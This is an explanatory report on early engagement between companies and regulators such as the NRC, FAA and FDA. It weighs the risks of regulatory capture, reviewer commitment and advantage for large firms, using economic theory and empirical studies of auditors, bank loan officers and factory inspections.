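# Early engagement with regulators: the risks of capture and of an advantage for large firms

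## What early engagement with a regulator is, and what could go wrong

Pre-application engagement is the contact between a company and a regulator before the company formally applies to build or sell something. It consists of meetings, reviews of draft documents and written feedback. US regulators of reactors, aircraft and drugs all work with companies this way, and for a novel design the early phase can last longer than the formal review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts every communication, meeting and document review before an application as pre-application engagement, and does not require companies to do it. NRC staff now plan to expand it, in line with a 2024 law and an executive order on reforming the agency.

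Early engagement carries two risks. Reviewers who have spent years helping to shape a design may find it hard to reject it. Firms that can afford years of meetings also get a benefit that other firms do not.

### From the first meeting to the application

An imaginary company with a new kind of gas-cooled reactor and no licensing experience would follow the steps in the NRC's *Pre-application Process* in order. It would first send the agency a letter of intent saying what it plans to build, where and roughly when. NRC staff would then open a project number and a billing account. Next, the company would draw up a regulatory engagement plan to notify the agency of the documents it means to submit, and introduce the project at a public kickoff meeting.

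The company then starts the technical work. It submits a white paper on questions where it mainly wants a reaction, such as how it would plan for emergencies. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports*, a typical review takes three to four months and 100 to 150 staff hours. The staff respond with observations, which contain no regulatory findings and which the company cannot later cite as pre-approval. The company should not present several options and ask the staff to pick one, because the NRC considers it inappropriate for a regulator to act as a consultant.

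A topical report goes further by asking for approval on a single critical safety question, such as how the company will show that its fuel performs as intended. Staff write a formal safety evaluation with conditions. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports*, staff will not review the subject again if the later application meets those conditions. The early work therefore binds the later decision, as the agency intends. The NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a staff draft that did not represent official policy, described a full programme of early reviews as equivalent to licensing in stages.

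The company can also let NRC staff read its draft application and look for gaps, ideally at least six months before filing. The NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2020) instructs staff not to tell the company what to write to make a passage "acceptable", and not to make safety findings on the draft. When staff assessed a draft from NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, they found "several challenging and/or significant issues", as quoted by Utility Dive, and the draft lacked some of the information they needed to evaluate the reactor core. After the draft is assessed, there is a last public meeting near the proposed site, and then the company files its application.

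The company mostly gains fewer surprises. If the agency's staff doubt a method, the company hears about it while it can still change the method without rebuilding the whole application. The 2021 draft also offered companies that completed the full programme a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one, provided they answered questions on time and the design did not change much after the early reviews. The time saving therefore depends on both sides treating early conclusions as settled. Reviewers get time to learn an unfamiliar technology, write guidance for judging it and take policy questions to the agency's commissioners before the formal review begins.

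X-energy, a real company in Rockville, Maryland, has followed much the same path. It began pre-application work on its Xe-100 reactor in September 2018. By March 2025 the NRC's *Xe-100* page listed 29 submissions: 17 topical reports, 11 white papers and an engagement plan. On 31 March 2025, X-energy and its partner Dow, the chemicals company, announced their application for a construction permit, which allows building but not operation. The agency set an 18-month review and, according to X-energy's *NRC Publishes 18-Month Review Schedule for Xe-100 Construction Permit Application*, cited the effectiveness of the early work. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported the permit on 10 November 2026, some nineteen months after the application and more than eight years after the early work began. The NRC (2026) counted it as the third construction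 permit for an advanced reactor that year. The dates fit the view that early contact shortens the formal review, but they don't show whether it did so by improving the design, by improving the paperwork or by making the reviewers readier to agree.

### Three regulators

The NRC licenses civilian nuclear reactors. A 2019 law requires it to recover most of its budget through fees on the firms it regulates. According to the NRC's fees page, applicants pay for every staff hour, at an hourly rate that Congress has since lowered for advanced reactors. An introductory meeting is free as long as nobody discusses technical matters. After that, a company pays in proportion to the amount of early advice it takes.

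The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on delegation to certify aircraft, letting a company's own staff make some safety findings on its behalf. The legal authority for this dates from 1958. The first programme that delegated to whole organisations was meant to use the experience and knowledge that manufacturers already had, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Under the current rules, in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a unit of two or more people inside the company performs FAA-approved functions, which can include finding that a design complies with the regulations and issuing certificates. The company must protect the unit from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA can reserve findings for itself, inspect at any time and for any reason, and withdraw the authorisation.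 In 2019, after a 2018 law required it, the FAA set up a separate office to oversee these companies, according to the agency's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

Delegation differs from pre-application engagement, in which the regulator still makes every finding. It belongs in the comparison because it is the extreme case of a close working relationship. A member of an aircraft maker's delegated unit works for the firm whose product the unit assesses, while an NRC reviewer who has advised a company for six years is still paid by the government and answers to government managers. If closeness biases judgment at all, the effect should be easiest to find under delegation. But because delegation is the extreme case, its failures are only weak evidence about what happens when government reviewers hold early meetings.

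The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and it meets with them at set points during development. Guidance that the FDA (2026) issued in August describes six types of formal meeting. The earliest is for developers of novel products who face an unusual problem well before the first trial in humans. Others come shortly before human trials, after the mid-stage trials (when the company is planning its large final ones), and just before the company applies for approval. The agency aims to hold a meeting within 30 to 75 days of the request, depending on the type, and recommends that companies ask no more than ten questions.

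Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA user fees, which fund much of its review work, rather than paying for each meeting. Fees covered about 77% of the cost of drug review in fiscal year 2025 ($1.36 billion, against $399 million from general appropriations), calculated from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency pools the money and aims to collect four-fifths of it from annual charges on drugs already approved, so the fee for an application does not go directly to its own reviewers. But the industry has collective influence. It negotiates performance goals with the agency before each five-year renewal of the fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, and those negotiations also set the meeting types and deadlines.

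Artificial intelligence differs from all three fields. No general US law requires a licence to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. But governments and outside evaluators now see some of these models before release, under agreements with the developers. These reviewers can therefore have long and close contact with a company without any power to refuse a release.

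### Capture, reviewer commitment and incumbent advantage

People often use "capture" for anything that looks too friendly between a regulator and a firm. It helps to keep three things apart.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions persistently favour the regulated industry's interest over the public's. It can happen without early meetings. If an agency's leaders expect to work in the industry later, or fear the industry's allies in the legislature, the agency might treat an application leniently even if its reviewers first saw it when it was submitted.

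Reviewer commitment is narrower than capture. It is a reviewer's reluctance to refuse a product because of the time, advice or reputation they have already put into it. Suppose an NRC engineer spent two years on a topical report and signed the safety evaluation. To refuse an application on that subject, the engineer would have to disown the earlier work. The same engineer might still be strict with a rival's design, in which case the industry as a whole gains nothing and the agency is not captured. Some reluctance is proper, because the company asked for an early ruling so that it could rely on it, and it couldn't do so if reviewers reopened settled questions without good reason. The reluctance becomes a problem when a reviewer discounts new evidence because of the earlier approval.

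Incumbent advantage is any benefit that established or well-funded firms get from a procedure and newcomers do not. It can exist even if every reviewer is fair. Ten white papers of typical length would take 1,000 to 1,500 hours of NRC staff time, normally at the company's expense, and a firm that cannot pay for them files its application with less idea of what the staff will object to. NuScale's contacts with the NRC before its first application lasted more than eight years and cost $12 million in fees, according to *Industry Issues Guidelines for Advanced Reactor Regulatory Interactions*, from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* describes a similar concern in 1958, when the FDA's parent department argued that drug fees would create hardship for small manufacturers. A firm's funding matters more than its age, though, because a start-up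 with rich backers can pay for as many meetings as an old firm, and its reviewers can become just as committed to its design.

The two risks to assess are biased decisions, which can result from capture or reviewer commitment, and unequal access. The distinction matters because a remedy for one risk may do nothing for the other or make it worse. Bringing in a new reviewer for the final decision might reduce commitment, but it would not make meetings cheaper. Free meetings for small firms would spread the benefit more evenly, but would also put more reviewers into long relationships with the companies they will later judge.

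### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a risk is coherent. For example, a model of a reviewer who cares about reputation, or of a firm deciding whether to pay for advice, identifies the conditions that would lead to bias or unequal access. But theory cannot show how large the effect would be, and a model with different assumptions may predict the opposite.

Experiments come closest to isolating reviewer commitment. A researcher can randomly assign some people to advise on a proposal and then ask everyone to judge the result, so any difference between the groups must come from the advising. But an hour in a laboratory is very different from six years of meetings, and the participants will not have to defend their verdict before a commission. Field studies of working inspectors or auditors are more realistic but usually lack random assignment, so their results may reflect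 other differences between reviewers who stay with one firm for years and those who move on, or between the firms themselves.

Approval statistics cover many real decisions, but they are easy to misread. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones filed in the previous fiscal year. These rates don't necessarily mean the agency is lenient. They could be just as high because early meetings helped companies run better trials, or because discouraging meetings persuaded the sponsors of weak drugs to drop out, so that they were never counted among the refusals.

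An outcome test avoids part of this problem. It compares how often narrowly approved products later fail with and without early contact, where failure might mean a withdrawal from the market or a severe new safety warning. If early contact only improves applications, the failure rate should be about the same in both groups. If it makes reviewers lenient, they approve weaker products, so the rate should be higher with early contact. The logic is sound, but the test is hard to run because failures are rare and can take years to surface. Detecting them also depends on how closely anyone looks, and regulators do not label their approvals as narrow.

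Fee records and data on firm size are the most direct source of evidence on unequal access. Where a regulator bills by the hour, its invoices show what each firm paid. They do not include the cost of the firm's own engineers and lawyers, or record companies that were deterred by the likely bill. A large bill is also not evidence that a firm received favourable treatment.

Legislators, inspectors and accident boards can obtain internal emails and sworn testimony, so their investigations can trace how pressure on one reviewer affected one decision. But they mostly investigate failures, because hardly anyone orders an inquiry into an aircraft that flew safely. Suppose an agency certified 100 designs and worked closely with the manufacturer on 90 of them, and two of the 100 later crashed. Even if close contact had no effect on safety, there would be about a four in five chance that both crashed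 designs were among the 90. An investigation can establish how a failure happened, but showing that close contact makes failure more likely also requires examining the successes.

Staff surveys cover more than the famous cases and can detect pressure that never led to an accident. But they record perceptions, which may be incomplete or skewed. Employees with a grievance may be more likely to answer, frightened ones may keep quiet, and a reviewer who has grown too fond of a design may not notice their own bias.

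The remaining evidence is in case files, which record what a company submitted, what the staff objected to and what changed before the decision. They are the best place to look for cases where a reviewer held firm or gave way after years of contact, and they include refusals as well as approvals. They are also incomplete. The NRC publishes much of its pre-application correspondence but lets companies withhold proprietary details. After a readiness assessment, it publishes a report but keeps internal the memos in which its technical reviewers first wrote down their concerns.

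## Theory: bias in the reviewer, and advantages for large firms without bias

The main theories of regulatory bias try to explain why regulation so often suits the firms it governs. They do not deal with pre-application meetings. Most attribute the bias to regulators' motives or loyalties, but *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed that large firms can have an advantage even when the regulator is neutral.

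### Regulation that suits the industry

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can do things that no firm can, such as forbid a rival to open. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines and had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

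Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate the article with the idea. His theory predicts protection for firms already in the industry, whatever their size. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, for example, it gave the smallest refineries quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had votes and allies too. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version of the theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can be good for public health and still hold back competition. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, for instance, and a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

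Stigler also told researchers to work out a policy's real purpose by looking at who gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. They count a policy as captured only if the industry itself knowingly pushed it away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. Because a motive or a benefit is not enough, they should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the nearest thing to a proven American case, does not fully meet this last requirement. They accept that such a strict standard may miss real cases, but think that mistaken claims of capture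 are far more common.

By this standard, a reviewer's commitment counts as capture only if the company set out to produce it. Showing that an industry has captured its reviewers therefore requires different evidence from showing that they are lenient, and leniency is easier to establish.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps newcomers out from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. They think corrosive capture accounts for most of the alarm in recent decades, and a lenient safety review would be an example of it. They insist that capture comes in degrees, and that where it is weak, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. By the same reasoning, some bias in early engagement would be a harm to weigh against its benefits, and not automatically a reason to stop the meetings.

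### Reviewers who stay silent and reviewers who come round

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, Laffont and Tirole (1988) proposed that a firm influences its regulator by paying it to withhold evidence. In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly through an agency. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't. The agency sometimes obtains hard evidence of the firm's costs. It can pass the evidence on or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot invent any. A low-cost firm wants the agency to keep quiet because an uninformed Congress has to leave the firm some extra profit.

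The payment can take forms other than a bribe. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal relationships, a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public, and pressure through politicians whom the firm supports. These are all less efficient than cash, so a benefit worth 1 to the agency costs the firm more than 1 to provide. Suppose the agency's silence is worth 12 to the firm and each unit of benefit costs the firm 1.5. The firm can then offer the agency benefits worth at most 8, and Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency 8 extra for evidence. In the model, Congress also changes the firm's contract so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence.

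The model is about a monopoly's costs, so only its mechanism carries over to safety reviews. Early meetings raise the chance that reviewers learn of a flaw while few others know about it. This helps the public if the reviewers record the flaw and pass it on, but if they might not, it gives the company a reason to pay for their silence. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, extended this line of theory to repeated dealings. They found that a firm may prefer to offer jobs rather than bribes because everyone can see it hiring former regulators, which makes its promise to reward leniency believable. But they also found that banning all such jobs is usually less efficient than allowing them depending on what the regulator reported.

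Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators can be influenced without any deal, because they more readily adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, having higher status, or being part of their social circle. Large financial companies typically have a team from their main regulator working on site. Kwak describes a visit to one such company in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the company's existing bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

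Years of technical meetings give reviewers many chances to form bonds with company staff. But these bonds are different from reviewer commitment. A reviewer might dislike everyone at a company and still find it painful to disown an evaluation they signed. Replacing the company's negotiators could weaken a friendship, but it would not reduce the reviewer's commitment to that evaluation.

Kwak's account is plausible but very hard to test. In the same chapter, he says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016), in response to critics who had asked how he could show that cultural capture happens. His best argument is the practical one that rules against only bribery and similar forms of influence leave all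 other forms unchecked.

### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Carpenter used a mathematical model of drug approval to examine whether large, old firms would still get better treatment if no firm had political influence and no firm made safer products than any other. He concluded that they would.

The regulator in his model guards its reputation for protecting the public. It treats approval as irreversible because recalling a harmful drug would not restore the reputation lost by approving it. As trial results come in, it updates its estimate of the drug's danger and decides whether to approve now or wait. Patients and firms press for approval, which counts against waiting, but waiting is useful because the next results might reveal a problem.

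Carpenter writes the harm observed after a review of length *t* as *X(t) = μt + σz(t)*, where *μ* is the drug's true danger and *σz(t)* is random noise. The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of *μ* falls to a barrier. If it knew the danger exactly, the barrier would be *δA*, where *A* is the political payoff from approval and *δ* is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. The more uncertain it is, the further below *δA* it sets the barrier, and so the better the results it demands.

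In Carpenter's model, firms with more past submissions can expect faster approval than equally safe firms with fewer. Firms differ in how dangerous their products tend to be, and the regulator learns each firm's tendency from its earlier submissions. If no other applications are pending, the regulator's uncertainty about that tendency (its variance) falls from 1 for a firm with no history to 1/2 after one approved product and 1/5 after four. With less left to learn, the regulator has less reason to wait.

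Familiarity can make up for a bad record. Suppose two drugs have identical trial results, but one comes from an unknown firm and the other from a familiar firm whose earlier products were more dangerous than average. The bad record raises the regulator's starting estimate of danger, but familiarity raises the barrier that the estimate must fall below for approval. If the record is only somewhat bad and approval comes early in the review, the familiar firm's drug is approved first.

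Firms that reach a market first have a separate advantage. Carpenter assumed that patients stop lobbying for new drugs once they have one that works. Imagine a disease with 1,000 patients and a series of drugs that each help half of the people who take them. The first drug helps 500 patients, the second helps 250 of the remaining 500, and the third helps 125 of the remaining 250. The regulator therefore gains less from approving each later drug and takes longer to review it. The gain falls most between the first drug and the second. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the regulator would gain no more from a second drug that worked for every patient than it did from the first, because only 500 patients still need one. Large firms have more capital and tend to enter new markets earlier, so they get this advantage more often.

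Established companies also cope better with waiting. The regulator in the model almost never approves a product quickly, and a delay that an established company can absorb may ruin a start-up with one product and nervous investors.

None of this requires a meeting before the application. But early engagement also reduces a regulator's uncertainty, so if Carpenter's logic holds, a company that has taken reviewers through ten white papers should get some of the same benefit as one with a long record of products. Cheap meetings could therefore help newcomers acquire some of the familiarity that older rivals built up over decades, while expensive ones could add to the advantages that firms with money already have.

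Researchers had already found that larger and more experienced firms got faster FDA approvals, and some had attributed this to capture. Carpenter proposed ways to distinguish capture from familiarity. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink or vanish among firms with the same number of past submissions. The advantage of early entrants should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, have organised. A firm's safety reputation should also affect its treatment, which capture theory doesn't predict. The two causes can coexist, since political influence increases the advantage of entering early.

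The model takes the flow of applications as given, whereas real firms decide what to submit partly by guessing how the regulator will respond. Carpenter argued that his main results hold despite this. He was less confident about a regulator whose first impression of a firm affects how it interprets everything it learns later, and said that the familiarity result may then fail. This is a serious reservation here, because regulators form first impressions during early engagement. He also suspected that staff turnover would hurt large firms less than small ones, because their public reputations do not depend on any one reviewer's memory. If he was right, rotating reviewers to prevent bias would disadvantage newcomers.

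### The approval threshold

Carpenter's regulator is unbiased throughout. A simpler example shows what bias would add. Suppose approving a safe design brings a gain of 1, approving an unsafe one a loss of 9, and refusing either 0. If *p* is the probability that the design is safe, the expected value of approval is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9. An unbiased reviewer approves when this is at least zero, that is, when *p* is at least 9/10.

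Now suppose the reviewer helped shape the design, and refusing it would bring a personal loss of 1, from embarrassment or wasted work. Refusal is now worth −1, so the reviewer approves whenever 10*p* − 9 is at least −1. The threshold falls from 9/10 to 8/10, and the riskiest approved designs are unsafe 20% of the time instead of 10%. With a personal loss of *c*, the threshold would be (9 − *c*)/10, so a reviewer who would lose 9 by refusing would approve anything.

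Early engagement can also raise approval rates without biasing the reviewer. A company might arrive with a design that is 70% likely to be safe, hear the staff's objections and fix it, raising the probability to 95%. Or the design might stay the same while the reviewer learns more about it. Suppose the threshold for approval stays at 90%, and without early contact the reviewer would put a design at 85% and refuse it. Months of study might move that estimate to 95% or 75%, with equal chances, so the reviewer would approve half of such designs instead of none. Closer study can also lead the reviewer to refuse a design that it would otherwise have narrowly approved.

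In practice, the applicant pays for most of the evidence and chooses when to stop collecting it, which the discussion so far has left out. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that runs costly trials, publishes the results as they come in and wants approval whether or not its product is good. In the first case, the firm can make only one request, which the regulator must accept or refuse immediately. The firm stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches the regulator's threshold for approval, because more tests could only hurt its chances. It gives up if the results look bad enough.

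Suppose that 36 of 72 designs are safe and that testing is free and instant. With a threshold of 9/10, the firms' testing leads on average to 40 approvals, including all 36 safe designs and 4 unsafe ones. With a threshold of 8/10, it leads to 45 approvals, including the same 36 safe designs and 9 unsafe ones. By lowering the threshold, the personal burden on reviewers more than doubles the number of unsafe designs on the market without adding any safe ones.

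Most regulators can refuse to decide until they see more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani found that a regulator with this power demands more evidence than the basic threshold requires, because it values the information and someone else pays for it. Firms respond by abandoning research sooner, including research on some good products. Both sides do better if the regulator commits at the outset to a standard more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case, because firms then keep testing. A regulator could make this commitment at an early meeting with a company by agreeing what evidence will be enough. Some leniency in a pre-application agreement may therefore be a sensible bargain rather than a favour to the company.

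They also found that a regulator can be too strict. When testing is free and nobody minds delay, a firm that controls the process gets too many bad products approved, while a regulator that fixes its standard in advance makes no errors. When testing is expensive enough, the ranking of the two tends to reverse, because a regulator that ignores the firm's costs and benefits rejects too many products. Society may then do better by leaving more control with the firm.

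### From the threshold to the outcome test

The outcome test checks whether early contact lowers the reviewer's threshold for approval. If early contact only improves designs or knowledge, products approved at the threshold should turn out unsafe 10% of the time with or without it. If it also makes refusal painful for the reviewer, the figure in the example rises to 20% for products with early contact.

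The comparison has to be between narrow approvals, those that only just met the threshold, because averages can mislead. Suppose that without early contact a regulator approves 100 designs that are each 95% likely to be safe, and about 5 fail. With early contact, 90 of the 100 improve to 99%, but the reviewers also approve another 10 at 80%, and about 3 fail. The regulator could truthfully report fewer failures even though its reviewers had lowered the threshold for the worst designs. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that many approvals will be narrow if firms stop gathering evidence as soon as they have enough. Real trials, however, deliver their results in large batches, and many products exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

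A researcher needs about 200 narrow approvals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,300 in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Drug regulators may eventually accumulate enough cases for some version of the test. The NRC has only a handful of advanced-reactor permits to study, so it will not have enough cases for a very long time.

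Products also differ in ways that change the right threshold. If a drug for a fatal disease brings a gain of 3 when it is safe, and the loss from an unsafe one is still 9, an unbiased reviewer should approve at 9/12, or 75%. A quarter of the narrowest approvals would then fail without any bias. Companies with urgently needed or unusual products may well seek more meetings, so a simple comparison could lead a researcher to attribute to the meetings a difference that comes from the products. Carpenter's model raises a similar difficulty, because its neutral regulator sets a higher barrier for familiar firms, meaning that it accepts a higher estimated danger from them at the same point in a review. It does the same for the first drug in a market. Standards fixed in advance, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, could also lower the threshold. A researcher would have to compare products with similar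 benefits, histories and rules of evidence before attributing the remaining difference to leniency.

The test also would not show why reviewers were lenient. A reviewer who knows a design is only 80% likely to be safe, but approves it to avoid an embarrassing refusal, produces the same failure rate as one who has come to share the company's confidence and sincerely puts the figure at 90%. The test cannot detect safe products that reviewers wrongly refused, because those never reach the market.

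## Experiments and field studies of reviewers close to those they judge

Researchers can test why reviewers are lenient by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the reviewers' findings change. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of this kind, which changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Studies of banks and factories examine two other possible causes, responsibility for an earlier decision and familiarity with a site.

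### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant normally chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. They both judge the plant and advise it on how to control pollution.

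The system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still look for a lenient auditor. Under the normal system they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

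The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 of them came under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they found. This is an example of pooled funding, in which no reviewed firm chooses or pays its own reviewer.
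- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

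The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system and found its audits badly unreliable. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points.

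Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

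The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, pooled funding alone would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. Accuracy pay may have had its own effect, since reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else might have caused the jump.

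Duflo and colleagues also cite a pessimistic claim from psychology, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial. In their trial, some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. This suggests that incentives can correct much of the bias. However, a firm can employ several teams, so the comparison is at the level of the firm, not the individual auditor, and auditors who visit for three days a year have little involvement in a client's interests.

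The trial is only indirect evidence about reviewers at the NRC or the FDA. An applicant doesn't choose them and can't cut their pay if they refuse its product, so the worst feature of the old Gujarat system is missing. The trial bears more directly on private evaluators whom a company selects and pays, including some who assess AI models. Re-checks would also be harder to arrange in a safety review than at a chimney, where a second team can repeat the measurement. Nobody can measure the true safety of a reactor that doesn't exist yet, so a second reviewer can only give another opinion.

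The trial also doesn't show whether giving advice biased the auditors. Both systems required recommendations, so advising a plant did not prevent a large improvement in honesty. But the researchers redrew the random assignments in the second year, so an auditor would rarely return to a plant it had advised the year before. Breaking up those relationships could have produced some of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields, where a reviewer needs time to learn the client's business, and reactor design is surely such a field.

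### Commitment to earlier decisions

Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a struggling investment despite clear bad news "escalation of commitment". Reviewer commitment is similar. Much of the early advice on preventing escalation came from research with students in controlled settings. Banks offer a more realistic test, because when a borrower stops paying, someone has to decide whether to admit that the loan was a mistake.

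Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected banks to become more willing to recognise bad loans when senior managers left, because the new managers would have less reason to defend the old lending. Executive turnover did predict larger provisions (money set aside for expected losses) and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so dismissals of managers after banks admitted losses do not fully explain the pattern.

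This fits the idea that people protect their own decisions, but new managers also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, since their predecessors get the blame and later results look better by comparison. The old managers may have been too slow to admit losses, the new ones too quick, or both. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many of the written-off loans the borrowers could have repaid.

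An obvious remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found only conditional support for it.

In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending decisions, but that some decision makers resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings. This resistance makes sense if a downgrade triggers the monitoring or replacement, because an officer who leaves the rating alone keeps control of the loan. In that case, the measures reduce escalation on the loans that are downgraded but discourage officers from reporting other bad loans.

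A regulator could easily make the same mistake by handing a file to a new reviewer whenever the first one records a serious concern. A reviewer who had spent two years on the project could then keep it by describing the concern as minor. A handover on a fixed date, like the three-year rotation that one multinational bank used for its loan officers, removes that incentive. It might also encourage candour, since a successor will soon read the file and could expose anything left out.

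A banker's position also differs from a regulator's because the banker lent the money and the loss appears in the bank's accounts. A reviewer who comments on a white paper has made no comparable decision, though signing a safety evaluation on a topical report is much closer to making a loan. If the banking results apply to pre-application work at all, they should apply more strongly to formal approvals than to informal advice.

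Lenient decisions can also occur when nobody has an earlier decision to defend. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards* analyses a bank's experiment with variable pay for small-business loan officers, who had long received a fixed salary. Approvals and later defaults showed that the new scheme led officers to put their own pay ahead of the bank's interest. Because the study uses defaults, it works much like an outcome test. It also suggests that when reviewers with early contact seem lenient, a rival explanation to check is that their managers may be rewarding them for getting products approved. Rewards for finishing reviews on time are less worrying, because reviewers can also earn them by refusing a product.

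### Familiarity with a site

Brands that buy from foreign factories often hire auditing companies to check for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

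Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, or about 0.3 fewer in an average audit, which found 6.5. Teams reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The study estimated the two effects together, so familiarity was associated with fewer reported violations even after accounting for who paid.

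The comparison was not a randomised experiment. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. That makes it less likely that managers sent familiar auditors to factories they already knew to be improving. The researchers also controlled for how many audits a factory had been through, because factories fix problems. On average, a second audit found nearly one fewer violation than the first, about three times the drop associated with a returning auditor.

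Nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, because the study had no re-checks like those in Gujarat. A returning auditor might be lenient with managers they have come to like, or might look again at the problems they found last time and miss new ones. Factory managers might also learn what a particular auditor cares about and fix that first. Short and colleagues could not separate these causes. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a second auditor would help with narrow attention but would not stop the first from doing favours.

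By contrast, teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations, although the gain shrank as experience grew. Each extra training course taken by a team's most highly trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations, so two extra courses would roughly offset the loss from a returning auditor. General knowledge of auditing therefore seems to help reviewers, but any benefit from knowing a particular factory seems too small to outweigh the drawbacks. Some auditing managers, however, told the researchers that returning auditors work faster because they know the site and its staff.

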